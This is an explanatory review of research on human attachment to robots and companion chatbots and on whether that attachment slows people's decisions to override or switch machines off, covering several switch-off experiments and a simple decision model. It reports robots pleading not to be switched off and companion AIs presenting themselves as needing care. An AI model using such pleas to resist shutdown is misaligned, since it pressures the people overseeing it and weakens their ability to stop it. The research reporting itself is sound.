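# Human Attachment to Machines and Willingness to Override or Shut Them Down

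## What attachment to a machine is, and how it could affect the decision to stop one

Some people form emotional bonds with the machines they live or work with. Bomb-disposal technicians have mourned a destroyed robot, owners of robot vacuum cleaners have grieved when one was sent for repair, and users of companion apps (chatbots built for friendship, romance or emotional support) call their chatbots friends and partners. But machines sometimes need to be stopped. A robot may be about to injure a bystander, an aircraft's software may be flying it towards the ground, or a chatbot may be making a lonely user lonelier. The question is whether someone fond of a machine would still stop it in time.

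Attachment to a machine matters because many safety arrangements ultimately rely on a person who can intervene, such as an operator with an abort command or a user with a delete button. If affection makes that person slower to act, the safeguard is weaker than its design suggests, though it may be stronger if affection makes the person more watchful.

Psychologists and roboticists have measured people's bonds with machines, mostly through questionnaires and interviews. Other researchers have watched whether people switch a machine off or take over from it, usually one they had first encountered a few minutes earlier. Very few studies measure both a lasting bond and a real decision to stop a machine in the same people, so it helps to define a bond strictly.

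### What psychologists mean by attachment

Attachment theory began with John Bowlby's observations of how babies responded to different styles of care from their mothers. He proposed that humans have an inborn system that leads them to seek a protective figure under stress. Mary Ainsworth provided the first experimental support for this idea. Later researchers applied the theory to adult couples, and then to people's bonds with pets, gods and treasured objects.

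Rabb, Law and colleagues, in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, use four features from this tradition to recognise an attachment. Attached people seek to be near the attachment figure, especially when something is wrong (proximity seeking). They suffer when it is gone (separation distress). They turn to it for comfort (safe haven). Because they can count on it, they dare to explore and take risks elsewhere (secure base). A toddler who wanders farther across a playground because a parent is sitting on the bench is using the parent as a secure base.

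Robotics researchers have often used the word "attachment" more loosely. Many borrow a definition from Donald Norman's work on emotional design, in which attachment to an object is roughly the sum of a person's good experiences with it. Rabb and colleagues call such bonds "weak attachment" and reserve "strong attachment" for bonds that show all four features to a high degree. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum.

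The most useful definition for studying the decision to stop a machine lies between those ends. It defines attachment as a lasting emotional bond to a particular machine, shown by seeking it out and being distressed at losing it. The definition has to include distress because distress could keep someone from stopping the machine. Whether the machine also gives its owner the confidence to explore the world matters less here.

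Several other states can look like attachment to an observer and could affect the decision to stop a machine in different ways. The mildest is liking, as when a museum visitor likes a guide robot but forgets it within hours. Momentary pity can be intense, but it needs no history with the machine. Someone may wince when a stranger's robot begs to stay on, and feel nothing about it the next day. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It often accompanies attachment, but the Roomba vacuum cleaner suggests that the two are not the same, because some owners bond with it even though it has no face and no emotional display. Rabb and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers who study only human-likeness are missing a deeper cause.

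Self-extension is an operator's sense that the machine is part of their body or stands in for it. The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft (a military drone flown by a crew on the ground, often from another continent) might feel this about the aircraft without feeling any tenderness towards it. Trust is a belief about how well a machine performs. A person can trust an autopilot completely without caring what happens to it, or be very fond of an old robot that everyone knows is clumsy. Relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants is usually called overtrust.

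Practical dependence is the hardest to separate from attachment, because it too makes people unhappy when a machine goes away. The difference is whether they would accept a substitute. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) suggests that an equally capable AI assistant may still not feel like the same companion. It also offers the hypothesis that trouble adapting to the loss of one particular AI could predict lasting distress beyond what general dependence on AI predicts. Rabb and colleagues make a similar point using the philosophers' distinction between a type and a token. People can become more attached to a robot that has become a token, through shared history or personal adjustments, than to one that remains an interchangeable example of its type.

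Two care-home residents in Canada illustrate the difference between being attached to a machine and valuing what it does. Both had used a robot for video visits, and *Living with a robot at home* (2026) records what they said about its removal. One mourned it: "I have a friend and he left." The other expected no change in his life, because he could reach the same relatives on the telephone beside his bed. The second man valued the robot's function. The first man's case is less clear, because he also said he had liked seeing people through the robot, and some of his sadness may have been about them.

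### Do people really become attached to machines?

Rabb and colleagues searched the literature on human-robot bonds for strong attachment and found hardly any. Paro, a furry robotic seal that therapists use with elderly people, came closest. It is always available, gives people something to talk about with each other, and soothes them. Residents of a care home spent much more time in the area where Paro was, although it was unclear whether they came for the seal or for the company around it. Paro's absence does not seem to have caused much distress.

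Other results in the same survey are suggestive but thin. Eight of nine people who had a robot called Max in their homes for three days were sad to part with it. Of children aged 9 to 15 who had just met a robot called Robovie, 84% said they would spend time with it if they felt lonely, and 55% said they would seek comfort from it if they felt sad, but they were predicting their behavior with a machine they barely knew. By contrast, students who spent a semester building their own robots grew very positive about them but reported no bad feelings at separation, apart from some sadness at taking the robots apart.

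Studies have found little strong attachment partly because of how researchers design them. Most are too short for a bond to form, and almost none observe people in distress, when attachment should show most clearly. The lack of strong attachment in the literature is therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't occur than it first appears. Mitchell and Jeon, who reviewed 30 studies of human-robot attachment in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, also asked for research to be grounded more firmly in attachment theory.

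Chatbots have reopened the question because companion apps can hold an open-ended conversation and recall last week's quarrel with a sister, which none of the robots in the older survey could do. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in a May 2026 working paper that users of such apps show all four features of attachment. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary of his case, *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, a study of 14 users of the companion app Replika found that they made the chatbot part of their lunch breaks and bedtimes, sometimes perhaps for hours. In another study, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to any person except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked theirs below the humans. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access and steady affirmation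 with very little risk of rejection.

*Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures two dimensions of human attachment as people experience them towards AI: anxiety, which is worry about being abandoned, and avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness. Neuroscience News reported that nearly 75% of participants turned to AI for advice and 39% saw it as a stable presence in their lives. Waseda University, where the work was done, said the findings mean that a framework for human relationships may also fit people's dealings with AI, but not that people are now forming genuine emotional attachments to it.

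That caution seems right, and such scales have a further difficulty. In a marriage, low anxiety and low avoidance indicate a secure bond, but with a chatbot the same scores could also come from someone who has no bond with it. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's 15-item AI Attachment Scale, developed across five studies with 1,259 participants, measures the bond more directly. It covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and what they call normative regard, meaning respect or moral consideration for the AI. This mixture is a little awkward for studying decisions to stop a machine, because closeness and moral regard could each make a person reluctant to do so, for different reasons, and a single total would not show which one was responsible.

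Frequency of use cannot replace such measures. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings on conversational AI* (2026) argues from users' accounts of friendship, romance and comfort that attachment cannot be reduced to how often people log on. It also warns that such accounts describe an experience without showing how common it is. Larger surveys do not settle how common attachment is either. In a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in four countries, reported by Silicon Canals, at least a third described some attachment-related behaviour, but one such behaviour falls well short of the full set of four.

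The remaining disagreement is partly about what an attachment figure has to be. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond with an AI as one-way but still calls it attachment. De Freitas stresses that a chatbot, unlike a film star or a teddy bear, answers back. McDaniel and colleagues argued in 2025 that people's dealings with digital assistants and chatbots increasingly resemble attachment. In a reply, *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems*, Guler, Coskun and Baser doubt that a chatbot can be an attachment figure and offer other explanations for the same behaviour. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, instead compared chatbots with the definition of a close relationship and found some of its characteristic features, including mutual influence and frequent, varied conversation over time.

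The dispute over what counts as attachment matters less to the question of stopping a machine than its intensity would suggest. Someone who cannot sleep because an app may close tomorrow has a motive to keep it open, whether or not the app qualifies as a secure base. The uncertainty about numbers does matter. Strong bonds to chatbots very probably exist, and bonds to robots look mostly weaker, but nobody has a good estimate of how many users of either would pass a strict test for attachment. These studies also measured only the bond, and none of them presented participants with a machine that needed stopping.

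### What "stopping" can mean

Overriding an automated system means overruling it or taking over its task while it keeps running, as when a driver grabs the wheel from a lane-keeping system. Nothing about the machine is lost. Shutting a machine down means switching it off, either temporarily or permanently, and the two can feel very different to someone who cares about it. Restarting a robot after lunch involves hardly any separation, while deleting an AI companion and its memory of three years of conversation separates the user from it permanently.

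People may not be sure what kind of act switching off a robot is. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) observe that human life offers only two comparisons for switching off a conversation partner: killing someone and putting someone to sleep. A person who thinks of killing will presumably find a brief shutdown much harder than a person who thinks of sleep. Their study is a switch-off experiment, in which researchers ask or allow a participant who has just interacted with a robot to turn it off. Such experiments often record hesitation time, the seconds between the request to switch off (or the robot's plea) and the participant's action.

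Retirement is a company's permanent withdrawal of an AI model or service from its users. Users who are attached to the system usually have no say in the decision, so they can express their attachment only through protest or grief. The people who do decide may have no bond with the system, though they may worry about losing customers who have. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of lost companions, similarly separates endings that the user starts, such as deleting an account, from endings that the company starts, such as shutting a service down or changing the underlying model, and from endings with outside causes, such as a broken phone or a failed payment. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the strength of the bond from users' grief after a company's decision, but very little about what those users would do if they controlled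 the off switch.

Sending a machine into danger is a different choice from shutting it down. An operator who drives a robot up to a bomb leaves it switched on but risks its destruction. Here, halting the robot or calling it back protects it. A theory that attachment only makes people unwilling to stop machines therefore makes the wrong prediction in this case.

### How a bond could change the decision

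The mechanism researchers cite most often, a theory called the media equation, does not require a bond with the machine. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed that people apply the social rules they learned with humans to computers, television and other media without thinking. A few cues are enough to trigger this, such as language, interactivity, or a role that a person would normally fill. In experiments, people gave a computer politer feedback when that same computer asked for it, and they applied gender stereotypes to computers. Reeves and Nass offer the evolutionary explanation that for thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the brain never learned to distinguish real social cues from imitations. Horstmann and colleagues add that social cues draw attention towards the conversation and away from the fact that a computer has no feelings.

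From this they predict that people should be reluctant to switch off a robot they have just talked to, since nobody switches off a human at the end of a chat. They also recognize that people routinely switch off electronic devices, and it is an open question which habit is stronger. If the media equation fully explains the reluctance, people should feel it within minutes of meeting a robot, and years of companionship need not add much to it.

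A second mechanism is the belief, or half-belief, that the machine is alive and can suffer. Even geometric shapes moving on a screen look alive to people if the shapes seem to act with a purpose. Horstmann and colleagues reason that a robot which objects to being switched off seems to have a will, and that acting against someone's will feels wrong. This feeling can influence behaviour whether or not it is correct, which depends on the machine's moral status, meaning whether its interests matter morally for its own sake.

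A chatbot that asks about its user's day and appears hurt by neglect encourages reciprocity by inviting the user to look after it. The HBS AI Institute describes this as one of De Freitas's newer ideas: companions present themselves as needing care as well as giving it, and users can come to feel responsible for the AI's feelings. Rabb and colleagues mostly set this aside because they were interested in robots that meet human needs, though they noted that designers sometimes make a robot seem vulnerable so that people will help it. Caring for a machine may well affect the decision to switch it off more than needing it does, because people who need a machine fear being without it, whereas those who care for it fear harming it, which can apply even to a ten-second shutdown.

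Fear of loss is the mechanism closest to attachment itself. The resistance it causes should increase with the permanence of the separation, so it should be strong for deletion and retirement, weak for a restart, and nearly absent for an override. It should also cause little resistance in a laboratory experiment, where participants will never see the robot again whether or not they switch it off. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from switch-off experiments to people who have lived with a companion machine for years.

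But fear of loss does not always keep people from stopping a machine. Poonsiriwong and colleagues open with a Reddit post from a married man who had role-played for some time as a prince protected by a female knight. He noticed that he was spending more and more time on it, uninstalled the app, and wrote that he felt empty and broken. He was attached by any ordinary standard, so his post shows that some attached people can stop, though one post cannot show how often this happens.

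Self-extension would work through the operator's sense of agency. If a robot's arm feels like the operator's own, cutting the power may feel like losing the use of a hand mid-job. The same feeling could just as easily make overrides quick and fluent, since people usually pull their hands back from a hot stove without hesitating.

The last mechanism concerns judgement, since fondness for a machine may make it seem more reliable. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use of conversational AI* (2026) describes users bonding with a system through conversation before they have seriously assessed its reliability, which then makes them more willing to rely on its recommendations. This reverses the usual assumption that attachment grows from trust. Taking study advice from a chatbot is quite different from ignoring signs of a dangerous fault,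 but if the effect carries over, an attached person could fail to stop a machine because they never saw the need, even if they felt no reluctance to stop it.

### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic helps to keep these mechanisms apart. The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a person believes there is a probability p that a machine is about to cause a harm of size H. Stopping the machine prevents the harm. If the machine was safe, stopping it causes a loss of size L, such as lost work, a missed conversation or the time to restart. Whether or not the machine was dangerous, the person also feels guilt, pity or fear of loss when pressing the button, and A measures how bad this feels.

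Letting the machine run has an expected cost of pH. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L + A. The person does better by stopping when the second is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

p > (L + A)/(H + L).

If H = 100 and L = 5, the threshold for someone with no feelings about the machine (A = 0) is 5/105, or about 5%. For someone attached enough that A = 10, it is 15/105, or about 14%.

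| Felt cost of stopping (A) | Stops when the believed risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0% |
| −3 | 2% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 100 | 100% (never stops) |

Here, attachment that makes stopping the machine feel only a tenth as bad as the harm triples the risk the person will tolerate. When a situation worsens gradually, the attached person therefore acts later. If the apparent risk climbs by one percentage point a minute, the indifferent person acts just before the fifth minute and the attached person after the fourteenth. If the risk jumps straight from zero to 90%, both act at the same moment. So attachment should matter most when the warning signs are real but weak.

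The model also separates practical dependence from attachment. Someone who relies on a machine for income or for contact with family has a large L, which raises the threshold even without any affection. A researcher who sees a user hesitate has to find out whether L or A is responsible, for example by offering an identical replacement, which removes most of L and leaves A unchanged.

A can also be negative when stopping a machine protects it, as when an operator halts a robot on its way to a bomb, because a person who is fond of the machine gains something by stopping it. With A = −3, the threshold falls from about 5% to 2%. At A = −5 it reaches zero, and the operator will stop the robot on the slightest suspicion. Attachment here makes people intervene sooner, which helps if the machine was about to hurt someone but is harmful if it was needed where it was going. In bomb disposal, the harm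 from a needless stop can be far greater than 5, because the alternative to the robot may be a technician walking up to the device.

All of this assumes that the person judges the risk correctly. Someone who has no felt cost of stopping the machine but, out of fondness, sees only a third of the true risk will wait until the true risk passes 14%. That is the same threshold as for someone who judges the risk correctly but has a felt cost of 10, so an observer who saw only when each of them pressed the button could not tell them apart. If one person has both distortions, the threshold rises to about 43%. Attachment could conceivably also make people more alert to risk, since someone who has spent years with one robot may be the first to notice that it is moving strangely.

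Better warnings and an honest record of past failures would correct the person who underrates the danger. They would not help the person who already knows the risk but cannot bear to act on it. That person might be helped by a stop that is brief and reversible, or by a colleague who has no history with the machine. To tell the two problems apart, researchers would have to ask people to estimate the risk before they decide, as well as measure how long the decision takes.

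## Experiments in which people are asked to switch a robot off

In a switch-off experiment the robot endangers nobody, so participants who hesitate do so for some reason other than misjudging a risk, perhaps pity, curiosity, or doubt about what the experimenter wants. Participants made a real decision about a real machine, but nearly all of them had met the robot only minutes before, so these experiments do not measure a lasting bond.

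### When the experimenter gives an instruction

The best-known experiment borrowed a scene from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut disconnects the ship's computer, HAL, while it argues with him in a slowing voice. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) used an iCat, a talking robot 38 centimetres tall with a cat's face that can look happy, sad or angry. Each participant worked with the robot for eight minutes on Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code. The robot gave half of the participants clever suggestions and the other half poor ones. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

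Before the game, participants read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. As soon as the experimenter told them to do so over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to plead, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The switch was a dial that slowed the robot's speech as participants turned it. Turning it back restored the speed, so they could change their minds partway.

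All 38 people in the analysis turned the dial to off. They differed in how long they took, on average:

| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

The often-repeated finding that people hesitated three times as long comes from comparing opposite corners of this table. Cleverness or agreeableness alone added only a few seconds to the lowest figure. The researchers dropped 11 of the 49 participants, the first seven because a software fault had given them the same puzzle several times and four more because of irregularities. That left only eight people in each "clever" group and 11 in each "poor" one. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 42 seconds for the difference between the extremes. The clever, agreeable robot probably did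 slow people down, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and Bartneck and colleagues urged great care with the results.

The researchers concluded that the robot seemed more alive when it was clever and agreeable. This is a little circular, because they had used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed. They also suggested that people were returning a favour to a helpful partner, as the media equation would predict. Enjoyment does not explain the pattern, since participants enjoyed the game less with the clever robot yet took longer to switch it off. Every robot pleaded, so the experiment cannot show how long people would have taken to switch off a silent one.

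Participants in the experiment were alone with the robot. They had been told to switch it off, but the experimenter did not repeat the instruction or push them, and they were free to leave the robot on. Some press accounts describe a harsher experiment. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots, especially when they beg for their lives* has an observing scientist forcing the participants to turn the robot off. GBH's *No mercy for robots* (2013) describes an authority figure modelled on the one in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who pressed people to go on giving electric shocks. IEEE Spectrum's *Good news humans have trouble killing robots* describes the procedure correctly. The errors may come from confusion with another of Bartneck's studies, which did copy Milgram's procedure with a robot as the victim.

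These participants complied without being pressed, which matters because forced compliance would be uninformative. In GBH's account, Bartneck recalled that people started to argue with the robot, telling it that they were sorry but it had to be done, and then still did not switch it off for a while.

Students in Hungary followed a similar instruction less often. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) had 106 students switch on a small humanoid robot called Nao and do a short task with it. Before the task, the researchers told the students plainly to switch the robot off at the end. As each student went to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students did not switch it off.

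That figure is less dramatic because all 35 students switched the robot off once the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the room, assured them that this was safe and would not harm the robot. Before that, some had announced that they did not want to turn it off, and others had said they did not know what to do. Őrsi and colleagues count all 35 as having complied with the robot's request, without separating those who refused from those who were unsure. Some may simply have been checking with the person in charge, which is sensible when a machine behaves unexpectedly.

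The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the working relationship made a difference. In one version the student and the robot were equals, each crossing a board of picture tiles while the other permitted or forbade its steps. In another the student supervised and only the robot moved. In the third neither controlled the other, and the student described a route through an imaginary landscape. Őrsi and colleagues expected equals to give in to the robot more often than supervisors, but 13 of 38 equals, 10 of 35 supervisors and 12 of 33 in the third group did not switch it off, which is no real difference. The groups differed only in timing, as supervisors tended to be quicker than the others when they overruled the robot and slower when they went along with it.

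The students who left the robot on do not seem to have been especially fond of it, since they were more likely to have felt tense about its request and uncomfortable working with it. The link with tension is partly a result of how tension was measured, because two of the four questions asked how unsure the student had been or how hard the decision was. A general dislike of robots predicted switching the robot off in the final statistical model, but a direct comparison of the two groups showed no difference in that dislike.

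The experiment had no group with a silent robot, so on its own it cannot show that the plea caused the 35 to stop. Some students might have stopped anyway because they worried about breaking an expensive machine. In the interview afterwards, six of the 106 showed some sense that they lacked expertise, and one of those six mentioned a fear of ruining the robot.

### When switching off is optional

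Horstmann and colleagues did include a silent robot, and replaced the instruction with an offer. At the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, supposedly to test a new algorithm. They planned a week of activities by showing the robot cards, then answered either-or questions about things like pizza and pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's lines. Afterwards, a voice over the loudspeakers said that saving the data would take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot."

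The robot then protested to 43 of the participants, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and said it was scared that it would not get light again. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 participants whose robot stayed silent.

The robot's plea raised the share of people who left it on from 2.4% to 30.2%, a difference of about 28 percentage points. The second share is nearly 13 times the first, but that ratio depends heavily on the one person in the silent group who left the robot on. With two such people the ratio would have been about 6, with three about 4, and with none it would have been undefined. The difference would have stayed between 23 and 30 points in all these cases, so it is the better figure to quote, though it is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 43 points.

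There is much stronger evidence that the plea had some effect than there is for the size of that effect. If the plea had made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments, by Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small tables). The result would have lost statistical significance at the usual 5% level if four more people had left the silent robot on, but not if fewer had.

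The 14 people who left the robot on explained why in their own words, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it was afraid of the dark. A 21-year-old man wrote that a good human does not want to put anything or anyone in a position to experience fear. Six did not want to act against the robot's will. Three said they simply had a choice, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Pity and respect for the robot's apparent will were the most common reasons, but others, such as having a choice or wondering what would happen next, had nothing to do with its welfare, so the 30% is not purely a measure of compassion.

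Horstmann and colleagues also varied the ten minutes before the decision. The friendly version of the robot joked, talked about its coming birthday, and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. The machinelike version noted each answer politely and moved on. The difference had no significant effect on whether people switched the robot off, and the friendly version was left on slightly less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a budding relationship made people reluctant. According to The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive are less likely to be switched off by humans* (2018), more than a third of the 22 people who heard the machinelike robot plead left it on. That leaves at most five of the 21 who heard the friendly one plead.

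Participants liked the friendly robot better, and those who liked it more reported more stress after the switching-off task but did not hesitate longer. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that these participants had formed a kind of affectionate bond, which seems an overstatement after ten minutes with the robot. Still, this is the closest these experiments come to studying attachment, and fondness seems to have made the task more unpleasant without changing what people did.

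The "free choice" was less clear to participants than the written description suggests. The researchers asked them whether the loudspeaker announcement had felt like a request or a free choice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer was 2.9, close to the midpoint, and answers varied widely. Many of those who switched the robot off presumably thought the experimenter wanted them to. If the offer had been more obviously neutral, a larger share of both groups might have left the robot on.

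### What hesitation time measures

Each team started and stopped the clock at different moments when measuring hesitation time. Bartneck and colleagues measured from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached the off position, so any time the participant spent listening to the robot's plea counts as hesitation. Horstmann and colleagues started when the plea had finished and stopped at the first push of the button. Őrsi and colleagues also started after the plea, but they used a stopwatch app by hand and stopped when the student either began to press the button or spoke to the experimenter. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, a study with a more violent request, the clock stopped when the participant stood up. The 34.5 seconds for the clever, agreeable iCat and the 14.4 seconds for the slowest group in Germany are therefore not comparable.

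The averages also cover different people. Horstmann and colleagues had no times for the participants who left the robot on, who were probably the most reluctant. Őrsi and colleagues timed everyone, and their students took longer when they left the robot on than when they switched it off. This difference undermines a comparison in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (2024), the summary of Őrsi's doctoral thesis. He compares his slowest group's average of 45.2 seconds with the 14.4 seconds of the slowest group in Horstmann's German study, and concludes that his set-up distracted people more.

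In the German study, people took about 5 seconds to switch off the friendly robot and 4 seconds to switch off the machinelike one when the robot did not plead. A plea added about a second for the friendly robot and ten seconds for the machinelike one, bringing the latter's average to 14.4 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The 14.4-second average comes from 14 people, and the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a few very long pauses may account for much of the increase.

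Horstmann and colleagues attribute the delay to surprise. People had spent ten minutes with a robot that showed no feelings, so when it suddenly expressed fear, they needed time to make sense of it. Those who had got to know the joking, chatty version had less to make sense of. The plea also slowed down people who were keen on technology, and the researchers think they may have waited out of curiosity about what the robot would do next. People with strongly negative attitudes towards robots switched it off just as quickly with a plea as without one.

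A long pause before switching the robot off is poor evidence of affection. In this study, the longest pauses came from people facing the robot that participants liked less. Reluctance, puzzlement and fascination can all make people pause, and the length of the pause doesn't show which one did. Some people may also have paused because they were unsure how the button worked. Half of those who tried to switch the robot off in Germany needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed help, because a Nao's button has to be held down and none of them had shut one down before. Horstmann and colleagues therefore stopped timing at the first push, but this doesn't remove any hesitation before it.

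For safety, the length of a pause may matter more than its cause. Őrsi argues that someone working with a dangerous robot cannot safely freeze for several seconds when it says something strange, and he recommends designing robots whose behaviour fits their job. This is reasonable advice, though no experiment of this kind has timed people when delay was dangerous. A pause caused by surprise should also shrink with repetition, since a robot saying it is afraid of the dark is probably no longer startling the fiftieth time.

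### Beliefs about minds, and what a shutdown looks like

If pity for the robot is part of the explanation, it should depend on whether people think a robot could have anything like a mind. *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (Spatola, 2019) tested this with a Nao that protested against being switched off while a human asked for it to be done. According to Őrsi and colleagues, people who saw the mind as separate from the body were more likely to switch the robot off than people who saw it as the product of processes a machine could in principle copy. The first group also tended to have more negative attitudes towards robots.

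The result fits the idea that people are reluctant to switch a robot off when they half-believe it has an inner life. But Spatola did not manipulate participants' beliefs, so something associated with those beliefs, such as religion or a general distaste for robots, could be responsible. Őrsi and colleagues add that he published relationships between variables but not how many people switched the robot off or left it on, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or compare it with the German and Hungarian figures.

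People can also see a machine as alive even when it has no face and doesn't speak. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had forty undergraduates at Reichman University in Israel sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned over and appeared to take an interest. A researcher then asked them to press the arm's power switch to "prevent overheating". For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as normally happens when such a robot loses power, and the arm went limp. For the other half, the arm folded slowly into itself, as if falling asleep, before the motors stopped.

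The researchers then asked the students to describe the experience, without prompting them to talk about life or death. Of the 20 who saw the arm collapse, 17 used negative words such as "dead" or "dying". Only three of the 20 who saw it fold up did so, and the other 17 mostly spoke of it resting, going to sleep or closing itself. Changing how the motors moved was enough to shift people from comparing the shutdown to killing to comparing it to putting someone to sleep.

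Students who saw the arm fold up judged it more likeable, intelligent and lifelike than those who saw it collapse, yet they found switching it off less upsetting. This suggests that how hard a machine is to switch off depends on what people think the switch does to it. People may find it easy to switch off a machine that seems very much alive if it seems merely tired. The result conflicts with a common assumption, shared by Bartneck and colleagues, that the more alive a machine seems, the harder it is to switch off.

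Oberlender and Erel measured only how people felt after pressing the button, so their study cannot show whether a gentler shutdown would make anyone press it sooner. Someone who has watched the arm fold peacefully might be quicker the next time, but the researchers did not test a second shutdown. A slow fold would also be dangerous if the robot had trapped somebody's hand and needed to stop immediately.

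### Comparing the designs

The four experiments that report how many people switched the robot off differ in nearly everything at once:

| Experiment | Request | What switching off meant | Plea | Left the robot on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Instruction | Permanent loss of memory and personality | Always | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Optional | A pause while data was saved | For about half | 13 of 43 with a plea, 1 of 42 without |
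| Őrsi and colleagues | Instruction | Routine end of a task | Always | 35 of 106 at first, 0 after reassurance |
| Oberlender and Erel | Instruction | A precaution against overheating | Never | 0 of 40 |

Everyone carried out the only shutdown that supposedly destroyed the robot's personality, while many people declined one that seemed temporary. This doesn't show that permanence is unimportant to people, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Participants in Germany heard the robot say that it might never see light again, so some may have thought the shutdown was worse than the experimenter had implied. Those in the Netherlands had known about the erasure from the start and had eight minutes to get used to the idea. The robots looked different, too. And with only 38 people, zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 8%.

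A clearer pattern appears when the studies are compared by what the experimenter asked people to do. In every group told to switch the robot off, it ended up off, although its plea sometimes led people to delay, argue with the robot or ask the experimenter a question. A substantial share of people left the robot running only when they believed that the decision might be theirs. This suggests that the reluctance is real but usually weaker than mild social pressure to switch the robot off. The results may therefore not carry over to someone who is alone at home with a companion robot and has no experimenter to reassure them.

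Whether the robot pleads to stay on also matters. Across Horstmann's silent group and the Israeli study, 82 people had the chance to switch off a robot that did not object, and only one left it on. A few minutes of pleasant contact therefore rarely stops people when there is no plea. When the robot did plead, about three in ten people did not switch it off straight away in both experiments that used a Nao and reported numbers. Őrsi takes this agreement as a sign that around a third of people will give in to such a request whatever the context. However, the two figures count different things. The German figure counts people who left the robot on when they had the option, while the Hungarian one counts people who paused or refused before receiving reassurance. Three versions of a board game with one robot in one laboratory also cover a rather small range of contexts.

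The literature has few true replications. When Őrsi looked for earlier work reporting comparable proportions, he found only the German study, and his own experiment repeated the plea without a comparison group in which the robot stayed silent. The best estimate of the plea's causal effect therefore still comes from Horstmann's 2018 experiment with 85 participants. Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 version in which people must shut down a chatbot that objects. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) comes closest, but it examines how companions respond when a user says goodbye, which ends the conversation without switching the system off.

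### What a few minutes in a laboratory leaves out

Participants had so little contact with the robot that fear of losing it can hardly have affected their decisions. The experiments are best at detecting immediate reactions, such as pity or surprise.

Real owners might be more reluctant to switch a robot off than the students in these experiments. But an owner may also have switched the machine off every night for three years and seen it start up unharmed every morning, and the students had no such evidence that switching it off was harmless. Horstmann and colleagues called for studies of people who switch a robot off after every interaction, and for experiments in homes and workplaces. Until someone does these studies, it is uncertain whether owners are more or less reluctant than strangers.

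The participants were also a narrow group. All of the Hungarian and Israeli participants were students, as were 96.5% of the Germans, and most of the Dutch sample had some connection with Eindhoven University of Technology. Average ages ranged from 21 to 25. Nobody tested children, lonely older people or trained robot operators, the people most likely to face this decision in practice. Students also know that experiments often have a hidden purpose. When a robot unexpectedly begs to stay on in front of two cameras, some will guess that this is the real test and may leave it on to appear kind or switch it off to appear sensible.

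The most important omission is any harm from leaving the robot on. The German participants had already finished their tasks, so there was no need to switch it off. In the simple model of the decision, the harm H is zero, so even very slight distress at switching the robot off, A, is enough to make someone leave it on. Someone who felt faint pity and someone in anguish would make the same choice. The 13 people who left the robot on therefore show that some people feel distress when a robot pleads, but not how much. To measure that, an experimenter would have to attach a bad consequence to leaving the robot on, and make it worse until participants switched the robot off.

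## Experiments on harming, risking or sacrificing a robot

People who switch a robot off can usually assume that it will start again. Several researchers have removed that reassurance by asking people to hurt or smash a robot. Others have asked people to choose between a robot's survival and human lives, but only in imagined scenarios. The people who struck or shocked real robots made a real decision, but they had known the robot for an hour at most, and usually for a few minutes.

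### Shocks and hammers

In Milgram's obedience experiments, an actor pretended to receive electric shocks. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, put a robot in the actor's place. Twenty students and employees of Eindhoven's technical university taught it word pairs and raised the voltage by 15 volts after every mistake. The robot shook its arms harder as the voltage rose and said things like "That was too painful, the shocks are hurting me." If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

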